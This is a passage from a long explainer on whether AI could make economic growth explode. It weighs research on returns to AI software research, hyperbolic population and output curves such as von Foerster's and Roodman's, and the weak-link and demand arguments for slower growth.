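| 9th | 48.0 months | 4.8 months |
| All nine | about 20 years | about 6 years |

Each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before if r is 0.8, and 11% less time if r is 1.2. After three doublings the two cases differ by only eleven months, so an observer would have trouble telling them apart early on, as with the exponential and the S-curve.

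When r is 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take only about nine years in total. At that point the formula gives an infinite value for A, which is why economists call this growth hyperbolic. With the same r but a λ of 0.5 instead of 1, reaching that point would take about eighteen years. Real software would reach some limit first, so the equation can describe the steep part of an S-curve but not where the curve levels off.

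Automation could matter a great deal even if r is below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that automating AI research would make progress much faster, and treats whether progress would keep accelerating as a separate question. Suppose a company replaced its researchers with so many AI copies that the first doubling of software efficiency took two months instead of twelve. With r at 0.8, each later doubling would take longer than the one before, but the software would still become a thousand times as efficient in about four years.

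### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The main evidence on diminishing returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), a study of how many researchers it takes to sustain a given rate of progress. It found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues reported that research productivity, which they defined as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, was falling almost everywhere they looked. It fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and around 10% a year for the average company in their sample. For the whole US economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while growth slowed a little, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

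In the equation, research productivity is δ · R^(λ−1) · A^(φ−1). It falls as the technology improves if φ is below 1, and falls as research effort grows if λ is below 1. Bloom and colleagues tested the common assumption that research productivity is constant, which requires both φ and λ to be 1. Their results contradict that assumption.

Despite these results, r can be above 1. Chip density grew by around 35% a year, while the research effort behind it grew by about 7%. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so r was about 5, even though ideas for better chips became much harder to find.

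Estimates for the economy as a whole are much less encouraging. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cites Bloom and colleagues' estimate that r is about 0.32, and reports 0.25 from its own attempt to reproduce that result. At either value, growth would soon slow down if AI took over all research but had a fixed amount of computing power and improved only as fast as general productivity.

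AI software is probably somewhere between chips and the whole economy. Epoch AI's best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change and record how much stronger it makes the program. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of tests, and converted the gains in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced them. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is only a little more than one standard error above this estimate, so the data are consistent with either outcome.

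Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The central estimate was above 1 in all four, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1, and each relied on a single average rate of progress and a count of people publishing in the field. The computer vision figures also measured how efficiently programs learn, rather than how efficiently a finished AI can do research. These data are far too weak to settle whether the loop will accelerate.

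### What if several kinds of research help each other?

So far the loop has contained only software. Better AI could also help design chips, run the factories that make them and increase the income that pays for more research. Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2021 reports on explosive growth and AI timelines, has worked with three economists on a model that includes these links.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research as a network of sectors, where research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. The model is "semi-endogenous", which means growth comes from research but ideas get harder to find, so a constant number of researchers cannot sustain growth.

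Two kinds of feedback counteract these diminishing returns. Technological feedback occurs when progress in one research sector helps another, as when better software helps people design better chips. Economic feedback occurs when higher output raises income, which pays for more research. If the two together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns, growth accelerates without limit, even if no single sector could produce that acceleration alone.

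A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that r is 0.8 for software and that developers make their software 10% better. The better software lets them do 10% more research, which improves the software by a further 8%. That improvement leads to another of 6.4%, and so on. The gains shrink each time and add up to about 50%.

Now suppose that every 10% improvement in software also leads to 3% more computing power, because AI designs better chips and earns money to buy them. Research effort then rises by 13%, which improves the software by 10.4%. Each round of improvement is slightly larger than the one before, even though r for software is still 0.8.

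Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI did all software research and that other sectors were 5% automated. The simulation reached a singularity, the point where the formula gives infinity, within six years, so the result does not require robots to run most of the economy.

The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so its six years are not a forecast of when that will happen. It also assumes that recent trends in AI are a reliable guide to what happens once AI has replaced every software researcher. A forecaster who accepts the model may therefore still extend today's trends too far.

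Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance of sustained acceleration from each loop alone at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The paper drew on then-unpublished mathematical work by two of the same economists. These odds are judgements, but their order makes sense because building more factories adds computing power directly, without requiring discoveries that may be getting harder to make.

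Anton Korinek, who also worked on the 2026 model, reached a similar view in a review of the economics of AI with Trammell. They found that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. This finding and the low values of r for the whole economy suggest that automated research could transform AI software much more easily than everything else.

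### Does the loop need more chips?

Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. The simple equation leaves this out because it treats research as only thinking. If a thousand AI researchers have to share the chips that a hundred people used before, many may spend their time waiting for results.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds this constraint by making research effort depend on both the computing power and the intellectual labour available for research. The outcome then depends on how easily one can replace the other.

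If extra thought can largely replace experiments, r above 1 is still enough for growth to accelerate. But if every advance needs a certain number of experiments, the available chips limit research effort. Growth would then accelerate only if φ were above 1, meaning that each discovery made the next percentage gain easier to achieve. Bloom and colleagues found that such gains became harder to achieve in almost every field they studied.

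A middle case gives researchers and computing power fixed weights. A rough calculation in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing power about two-thirds of the weight. Doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips would then raise research effort by only 26%. The effective returns fall to about a third of r, which puts them below 1. On this estimate, software alone could sustain an acceleration only if r were above 3.

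AI might escape part of this constraint by reducing the computing power that experiments need. If better software lets researchers learn as much from a small training run as they once did from a large one, the same chips support more useful experiments every year. Epoch AI warns that software progress may not reduce this need much, in which case the simple equation overstates the chance of acceleration. It also notes that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because researchers needed better hardware to discover better software.

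Epoch AI could not settle this from its data, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes testing it directly, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing their progress. Even if computing power strictly limited progress, that limit would apply only while the number of chips stayed fixed. AI companies are buying far more chips each year, which could keep progress fast but would tie it to how quickly people can build factories and power stations.

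### Why didn't earlier research tools cause an explosion?

AI is not the first technology to help people invent things. Printing spread discoveries more quickly, and microscopes and telescopes let scientists see what they had missed. Computers come closest to the proposed loop, since engineers have long used software running on one generation of chips to design the next. Yet the industry came to need 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling chip density at the same rate. Research productivity across the US economy rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, but by the 2000s it had fallen by a factor of 1.7 from its 1980s level.

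This is a serious objection to the view that growth will take off as long as a technology helps with its own improvement. Karnofsky answers that computers have done only part of the work of innovation. People still had to do the rest, and the number of people grows slowly.

Simple arithmetic supports Karnofsky. Suppose a research project consists of equally long tasks that must be done one after another. If a machine does half of them instantly, the project goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. However good the machine becomes at its own tasks, the project cannot go any faster until it takes over more of the human ones. So a computer that is a million times faster may make research only a few times faster if scientists still have to choose the questions and interpret the results. This limit disappears only when the machine does all of the tasks.

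If machines and people can easily replace each other, progress can accelerate before all research is automated, or may not accelerate even then. Suppose research effort is a weighted mix of AI and human work, like the mix of chips and labour in the middle case above. With r at 1.2 and plenty of computing power, progress would accelerate once AI had more than 83% of the weight. With r at 0.8, it would not accelerate even at 100%.

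The speed of automation matters too. In the example with separate tasks, the maximum speed of research doubles each time machines take over half of the remaining human work. Diminishing returns could offset most of that gain if each doubling took a generation, as it might have with earlier tools, but if it took a year, research could speed up enormously before machines took over the last human task. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if automation advances fast enough.

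Current measurements show partial automation. Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-times speed-up at Anthropic to AI. A company would get the same speed-up if machines instantly did about 41% of a series of tasks and people did the rest at their old speed. A tenfold speed-up would require machines to do 90%. The remaining tasks may also be the hardest to automate, as the developers of driverless cars found.

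## Does the long history of economic growth point to an acceleration?

A feedback loop like the one forecast for AI research may have accelerated economic growth earlier in human history. More people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. If that is right, the steady growth of the past 150 years is an exception to an older pattern of acceleration.

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a striking version of this idea in *Science*. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a formula to them:

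N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. In the formula, N becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026. The date was a joke, but the curve matched the population estimates with a typical error of 7%. The paper argues that fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food as their numbers grow, whereas people can talk and cooperate, so a larger population might cope with nature better than a small one.

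| Year | Formula | Real population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

For more than thirty years there were more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994. Soon afterwards the population fell below the prediction. By 2020 the formula gave more than three times the actual population, and on 13 November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people.

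### How can growth reach infinity on a particular date?

The population formula is a case of hyperbolic growth, which follows from this equation:

dY/dt = a · Y^(1+b)

Y is the size of whatever is growing, a sets the pace, and b describes how strongly the growth rate depends on Y. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, a · Y^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and Y grows exponentially. If b is above zero, every doubling of Y multiplies the growth rate by 2^b.

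The equation is easier to solve for Y^(−b), a number that shrinks as Y grows. It falls by the same amount, a · b, every year. If Y starts at Y₀, the solution is:

Y(t) = (Y₀^(−b) − a · b · t)^(−1/b)

The expression in brackets falls by a fixed amount each year until it reaches zero, at which point Y is infinite. This happens after 1/(b · g) years, where g is the growth rate at the start.

Each time a quantity doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^b, so each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before. The table shows three quantities that all start growing at 1% a year.

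| Doubling | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 69 years | 59 years | 50 years |
| 2nd | 69 years | 41 years | 25 years |
| 3rd | 69 years | 29 years | 12.5 years |
| 5th | 69 years | 15 years | 3 years |
| All of them | no end | 200 years | 100 years |

When b is 1, the doublings take 50, 25, 12.5 years and so on, adding up to 100 years. Von Foerster and his colleagues estimated b at almost exactly 1.

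Nothing real becomes infinite, so the date is only the latest time by which the equation must stop working. Measured in years, the forecast went only 4% beyond the period covered by the data, and von Foerster's team therefore thought it was fairly safe. But population had doubled only about four times between the year 1 and 1958, and the formula implied infinitely many doublings in the remaining 69 years.

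### Why did the population curve fail?

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory to explain the curve in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He started from the fact that an idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will make technology improve twice as fast. He also made the assumption, associated with Thomas Malthus, that for most of history better technology led to more people instead of higher incomes. The population's growth rate should then be proportional to its size.

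Kremer's figures fit this well. In 1750 there were 720 million people, and the population was growing by 0.45% a year. By 1960 the population was 4.2 times as large and growing 4.5 times as fast, at 2.0% a year. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Those with more land, and therefore more people to begin with, had faster growth in both technology and population.

The pattern ended because people began to have fewer children as they became richer, a change known as the demographic transition. The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

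A fuller version of Kremer's model includes this change. In it, technology eventually improves faster than the population can grow, so incomes start to rise. At first, higher incomes lead to more surviving children, but beyond some level they lead to smaller families, which ends the acceleration.

Von Foerster and his colleagues correctly expected technology to keep up with population growth. They also thought that stabilising the population would take deliberate controls, and mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children. In most countries, birth rates fell without any such tax. They had wrongly assumed that people would go on having children as before.

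### What happens if we count output instead of people?

Total output has kept growing faster than population, because people have become richer. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, therefore applied the same kind of equation to the world economy. He assembled estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. They rise from $1.6 billion a year (4 million people living on $400 each) to $73.6 trillion, in 1990 dollars.

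Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve through such figures. Roodman wanted to allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, whose effects persist, so he borrowed a method from finance, where economists model share prices as a trend plus continuous random shocks. He fitted this kind of model to the figures and used it to simulate 10,000 alternative histories. In some, the economy took off thousands of years early, and in others it had still not taken off by the year 5000. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

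Roodman estimated b at 0.55. He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output a possibility instead of a certainty, but starting from 2019, the chance that output would never become infinite was still only about 1 in 10^69. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of annual growth reaching 30% by 2043.

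Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow enormously or collapse, though he did not believe that output would become infinite. When he extended a related model to include natural resources that economic activity uses up, output shot upwards and then crashed.

The date depends heavily on the data. When he used a million years of estimates, it moved to 2041 or 2060, depending on how he treated the years since 1950. When he used his main series but stopped in 2000, the median was 2031, and with output figures from DeLong (1998) for the same period, it was 2022.

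The 2047 date also doesn't fit recent growth. Under the equation, if output becomes infinite in 2047 and b is 0.55, the economy should have been growing by about 6.5% in 2019, leaving random shocks aside, but it grew by only about 3%. Starting from 3% with the same b, output would not become infinite until about 2080. For it to do so by 2047, growth would have to return to the old trend as well as start accelerating again.

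### A smooth curve or a few jumps?

The economist Robin Hanson instead reads the same long record as a series of eras, each with roughly exponential growth. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) divided two million years of output into three eras, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each era, and about a hundred times faster than in the era before.

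Hanson thought this "weakly suggests" that another era could begin within a century, with output doubling in days instead of years. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, and at a hundred times that pace it would double about every ten weeks. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls his paper the main attempt to explore what might follow if history moves in such steps. Three eras include only two transitions, which is very little evidence about the size or timing of a third.

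In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubted that the record shows a long acceleration. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seemed to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He agreed that growth rose sharply in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and thought a single transition from slow to fast growth fitted the record at least as well.

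The early evidence for acceleration is fragile because it depends on uncertain population estimates. On Kremer's figures, population grew by an average of 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and by 0.061% from then until 1500. But if there were 255 million people in the year 1 instead of 170 million, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, which means growth slowed. One historical database puts the uncertainty for that year at plus or minus 75%, so an error of this size is well within range.

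Garfinkel also fitted the growth equation to population data that ended in 1700. His estimate of b lay between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, the value for exponential growth. He also questioned Kremer's explanation. Early farmers increased their harvests largely by clearing more land and spreading crops and animals to new places, which can happen without many new inventions. Some of the population growth after 1500 came from potatoes and maize brought from the Americas, a one-time gain.

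In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too unreliable to use. He thought bad data should leave people closer to their initial view, and he considered continuous acceleration the simpler view. A model with three separate eras has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better than a single curve, but he thought it fitted the data since 1500 very badly. Garfinkel answered that a messy transition lasting several centuries would not look like a neat sum of exponentials either.

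Roodman pointed out in the same discussion that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b was 1, the value Kremer had found, though any value above zero leads to infinite output. Jumps in growth might do so too. If Hanson's next era began and another followed it with growth a hundred times faster again, output would double in less than a day. Roodman did concede that he found it quite plausible that growth speeds up in separate episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past.

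His results support that concession. When he used only data up to 1700 to predict output in 1820, actual output was at the 95th percentile of the predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high relative to the predictions, while every figure since 1990 was low. If growth followed a smooth curve with random shocks, the surprises should not cluster like this.

Multiplying or dividing the oldest figures by almost three, and changing later ones by less, moved Roodman's median date only to 2043 or 2050. This does not answer Garfinkel's criticism, because it shifts the early figures up or down together and keeps the general shape of the record. His criticism does not affect the undisputed point that growth is far faster today than it was in 1500, but it is unknown whether growth had already been accelerating for ten thousand years.

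### Why would AI restart the acceleration?

In his 2021 report on explosive growth, Davidson offered an explanation for both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the past century. He argued that before about 1880, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Then families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, so extra output no longer led to more people. From about 1900, growth in those countries stopped accelerating.

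Roodman illustrates why that link matters with a hypothetical economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills together doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output ninefold, to 36.

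If technology never improved, output would only double each generation. If the number of workers stopped responding to output, machines and better technology would have to sustain the acceleration alone. Davidson reads the evidence as showing that they could not. Growth instead settled at a rate where the rising number of researchers offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

AI could repair the broken link if it could do people's work in both production and research. A richer economy could buy more chips and run more AI workers, who would have more ideas and make the economy richer still. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, which dates the end of the old acceleration to that year, similarly suggests that AI might turn money into researchers. This loop would cover the whole economy, while the research equation discussed earlier covered only AI software. It would require AI much more capable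 than one that helps researchers write code.

Restoring the old loop would not by itself produce the growth that some AI insiders have suggested for the coming decade. If the loop started working again today, with b at 0.55 and growth at 3%, growth would take about 55 years to reach 30%, according to the equation. For explosive growth to arrive in the 2030s, the new loop would have to be much faster than the old one.

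AI might accelerate growth, since parents need about twenty years to raise a worker, while a company can copy a trained AI as soon as it has a chip to run it on. But we can't learn how much difference this feature of AI would make from the history of farming or population growth.

Davidson gave two other reasons to take explosive growth seriously. First, even models that economists designed to explain steady modern growth usually predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers well enough. Second, growth has risen a great deal in the past, so even someone who trusts none of the models can't rule out another rise just because growth has been steady for 120 years. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain".

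### Do the models need exactly the right numbers?

Samuel Hammond argues in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) that explosive growth is mostly a product of how economists write their equations. He starts from a simple model in which machines do all the work and output is A · K^α, where K is the amount of capital, including AI workers, and A is the level of technology.

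If α is exactly 1, twice as much capital produces twice as much output, and growth is steady. If α is slightly lower, each addition to capital produces less extra output than the last, and growth gradually slows towards zero. If it is slightly higher, output eventually becomes infinite. Economists call this a knife-edge condition, and Hammond thinks nobody can measure α accurately enough to base a forecast on it.

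Whether α is exactly 1 matters most in the very long run. Suppose people always invest the same share of output, and capital grows a thousandfold. With α at 0.95, growth ends up 29% slower than it began, and with α at 1.05 it ends up 41% faster. In neither case has growth stalled or become infinite. It matters far more whether AI can raise α from its usual value of around a third to near 1, which depends on how much human work AI can replace.

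Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose 2023 paper Hammond was criticising, have another reply, which is that a growing economy also pays for more research, and this raises A. Their model adds the returns to research across the whole economy, r, to the returns from capital, α, and growth accelerates if the sum is above 1. They use Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32 for r, so α needs to exceed only 0.68. If machines could do everything, α would be close to 1 and the sum would be well above 1.

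Hammond expects r to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major technological breakthrough, because economists measured r under conditions quite unlike a world full of AI workers. He also doubts that productivity gains in one business add up across the economy. A pizzeria might become more productive as it makes more pizza, but people tire of pizza and buy hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may not help much with hamburgers.

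Erdil and Besiroglu's reply deals with the narrow complaint about the knife edge. It does less to answer the broader complaint that their model applies a number measured in one kind of economy to another. Hammond himself expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, through a series of S-curves that eventually settle at a higher steady rate, but he struggles to imagine growth staying at 30% a year.

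### What does the slowdown since 1970 show?

World output has doubled more than twice since 1970, but its growth rate has not increased. With b at 0.55, each doubling should have raised the growth rate by 46%. Output doubled only between fifteen and sixteen times from 10,000 BC to 2019, so the recent doublings are more than an eighth of those in Roodman's record, even though they cover only about fifty of its 12,000 years. They also come from the most reliable part of the record.

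Davidson's theory explains the slowdown because it predicts that growth would stop accelerating once people had fewer children as they grew richer. Roodman points out that bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment ended long pauses in the past, but he is unsure whether this one will end too. His explanation could fit almost any century in which growth fell short of the trend. Davidson's is better because it identifies both the link that broke, between rising income and population growth, and what would restore it.

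The theory also gives a reason to doubt that 2% growth will continue indefinitely. If growth depends on a rising number of researchers, and population growth keeps slowing, growth should slow too unless AI takes over some of their work. Davidson considered such stagnation highly plausible. In the most thorough survey of experts he could find, every expert gave at least a 90% chance that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year, on average, until 2100. The organisers had shown them growth figures for the twentieth century, but not the longer record.

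### Is fitting the curve itself the error?

Von Foerster and his colleagues made an error similar to extrapolating the technology of the day. They extrapolated a curve that fitted very well, rather than a fashionable machine, and assumed that the behaviour behind it would stay the same. A reader commenting on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* said it was the "natural fate" of models of early growth to fit for a while and then stop fitting.

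Roodman's curve seems to be going the same way. Adding 19 years of data, from 2000 to 2019, delayed the median date at which it reaches infinity by 16 years, from 2031 to 2047. Using 2047 as a forecast for AI means extrapolating a trend that broke decades ago.

Steady growth is an extrapolation too. Roodman notes that the best-known models of it, which go back to the economist Robert Solow in the 1950s, produce a constant growth rate because they assume that technology improves at a constant rate. The economist Thomas Philippon, whom Hammond cites, thinks even this is too optimistic. He finds that US productivity has risen by roughly the same amount each year, not the same percentage, with a single change of pace around 1930. If that continues, percentage growth will slowly decline. Accelerating, steady and linear growth can each fit some part of the past, but over a century they lead to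 very different economies.

The case for AI-driven growth does not have to rely on any of these curves. Davidson argues that a process that once made growth accelerate stopped for a known reason, and that AI workers could restart it. This argument depends mainly on whether AI workers can replace human ones and whether a richer economy would build more of them, so someone could accept it while rejecting every ancient population figure. The long record makes a large change in growth easier to believe, but it cannot be used to date that change, because past population figures contain no information about when AI will be able to do a researcher's job.

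## Could the economy stay slow even if research speeds up?

Even if AI took over most research within a few years, people would still have to wire buildings, nurse patients and settle disputes. Total output might grow little faster than they could do that work. Many economists expect only modest growth from AI because of bottlenecks like these.

Jones (2026) set out the argument in *AI and Our Economic Future*, in the summer issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Jones's extreme example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber seal brittle. Nothing else on board could make up for that. In most work, a weak part does less damage. A phone maker with a poor advertising campaign, for example, will still sell some phones.

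### What does automating half of all tasks achieve?

Imagine an economy with easy tasks, which machines can take over, and hard ones, which they can't. In the simplest version of his model, Jones makes total output the harmonic mean of the two:

Y = 2 / (1/E + 1/H)

E is the amount of easy work that gets done and H is the amount of hard work. Both start at 1, so output is also 1. If machines double E, output rises to 1.33. If they raise E tenfold, output reaches 1.82, and if they raise it a thousandfold, output is just short of 2. Even an unlimited amount of easy work would only double output, because H stays at 1.

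If tasks that make up a share s of the economy become free, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this to software, which accounts for about 2% of US output. Unlimited free software would make the US only about 2% richer.

Doubling output is a large gain, but the growth rate depends on how long the doubling takes. The table shows the yearly growth that automation alone would produce.

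| Share of tasks that become free | Output is multiplied by | Over 30 years | Over 15 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 | 1.4% | 2.7% | 8.4% |
| Half | 2 | 2.3% | 4.7% | 14.9% |
| Three quarters | 4 | 4.7% | 9.7% | 32.0% |

Automating half of all tasks in five years produces faster growth than automating three quarters of them in fifteen. The speed of automation therefore matters as much as its extent. In either case, the extra growth ends once no more tasks are being automated.

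These figures leave out what happens to the workers. If half the workforce had been doing the easy tasks, and they all moved to the hard ones and did them as well as the people already there, H would double too. Output would then be four times its starting level instead of twice. Retraining that many people would take years, but many could change jobs over fifteen years, so the simple formula probably understates the gain.

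The result also depends on how well more of one task can make up for too little of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0.5 in the harmonic mean. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes weak links more restrictive. They consider a case where AI can do unlimited cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. Output would rise by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3, rise by half if it is 0.5, and more than triple if it is 0.75.

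### How fast do weak links disappear?

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti first measured past automation. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how far machines had taken over each task. By this measure, machines did a third of the private sector's tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth that followed would not have happened.

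Jones and Tonetti attribute most past growth to moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Their simulations continue this process and add a feedback loop in which machines take over tasks in research as well as production, and the resulting ideas make machines better.

In the slower simulation, machines keep improving at their past rate in the private sector, which is 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with steady growth. In the faster one, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

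Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040. They warn that their numbers may change.

Jones and Tonetti also tested whether it matters if people always have to do the last 3% of tasks. In the slower simulation, it makes no visible difference for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do everything, but otherwise eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. Growth figures from the first 75 years would not show which outcome was coming.

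The measure of past automation is fragile, and Jones and Tonetti call it "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the private sector's gap between machines and people could be as small as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6. The faster simulation also starts with 4.2% growth in 2020, about twice the present American rate, so the economy is not on that path so far.

Jones expects something between rapid acceleration and business as usual. He thinks growth could pass 5% a year if AI eventually removes almost all weak links. He had finished the article, including its case for slow growth, before Anthropic approached him. Since 30 June 2026 he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of the company, whose chief executive talks of 10–15% growth.

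### What has overtaken Acemoglu's estimate?

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, the lowest in Cunningham's collection of forecasts, also treats the economy as a set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti note that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices the same year and estimated 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, about ten times his figure.

To estimate how many tasks AI could affect, Acemoglu relied on what researchers thought the language models of the time could do. In June 2024, AI had a 50% success rate on software projects that take a person about 11 minutes. By mid-2026, according to Jones, it had the same success rate on projects that take 12 hours. AI has not yet had a large effect on output, so growth statistics have not refuted Acemoglu's forecast. But the forecast describes the effect of a much weaker technology than the one companies are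 now adopting.

### Who would buy the extra output?

Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are exploding, but still consider growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next ten to fifteen years. They were responding to predictions like that of Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher who advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas take to mean growth of 100% a year. They expect AI to affect growth only after "long and variable lags", a phrase they adapt from Milton Friedman's description of monetary policy.

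Weak links are one reason to doubt that automation will reach the whole economy as quickly as double-digit growth would require. Moll and Imas's other doubts concern demand. If a factory can produce ten times as much but its customers want only twice as much, its output will only double.

The economist Diane Coyle, writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy in December 2026, uses the history of lighting to show how the economy could stay slow even if research speeds up. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work for about three hours to pay for an hour of comfortable reading light. By the late twentieth century, they had to work for less than half a second. Yet electricity generation is now only about 2% of the British economy, and printing is 0.5%. People use far more light and print than they used to, but these industries no longer drive growth.

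Coyle expects the same to happen to AI. She predicts that as machines make cognitive work cheap, people will spend a larger share of their income on other things, and companies will compete more on trust and human relationships. Economic growth will then depend on finding unsolved problems that people care about.

Coyle's history explains why one cheap product stops adding much to growth, but electric light could not help anyone invent the next product. She accepts that AI, by contrast, may greatly speed up discovery in health, materials and energy. If it does, it could keep supplying new things that people want to buy. Her case for slow growth would then depend on how much people want things that only other people can provide.

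Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues in a Bank for International Settlements working paper, *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, that automation on this scale would raise the share of output that goes into investment. Consumers would buy a smaller share, and companies might then earn too little from them to justify further AI innovation.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reach a very different conclusion by assuming AI that can replace human workers in most or all jobs. Both worked at the research group Epoch AI at the time and have since founded Mechanize, a start-up described in the podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* as "dedicated to fully automating work".

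They identify three drivers of growth. The first is a loop in which a richer economy pays for more AI researchers, whose ideas make it richer still. The second is that companies could build AI workers much faster than people can raise children. The third is a burst of output if automation happens quickly, as in the five-year column of the table above.

The number of AI workers could drive explosive growth even if technology stopped improving. Erdil and Besiroglu use a standard model in which the economy invests part of its income in ordinary equipment and part in AI workers. Growth exceeds 30% a year if:

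c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Here c is the cost of building an AI system that does one person's work, and s is the share of income that the economy invests. The estimate of c is about $15,000, based on chip prices and a rough figure for how much computing the human brain does. The share s would then have to be about 20%, which Western countries have invested in the past.

The growth estimate is sensitive to the cost of an AI worker. If that cost were $150,000 instead, the same model would give growth of about 6%. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that equipment loses its value slowly, but if chips last only five years, companies have to replace a fifth of their AI workers every year before they can add any.

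Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth. They take regulation seriously, but think governments would have to cooperate worldwide for a long time to hold AI back, even as the rewards for using it grew and the cost of training it fell.

Other critics say that land, energy or physical laws will limit output. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that these critics rarely calculate how soon a limit would take effect. This is fair, because a limit that stopped growth only after output had risen tenfold would still allow almost nine years of growth at 30% a year.

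They are less convincing on the objection that people will prefer human-made goods and services, which they say underestimates AI that can flexibly replace human labour. Someone who wants to confide in a human priest or watch human athletes will not be satisfied by a more capable machine. How much this matters depends on how much of their income people would spend on such things.

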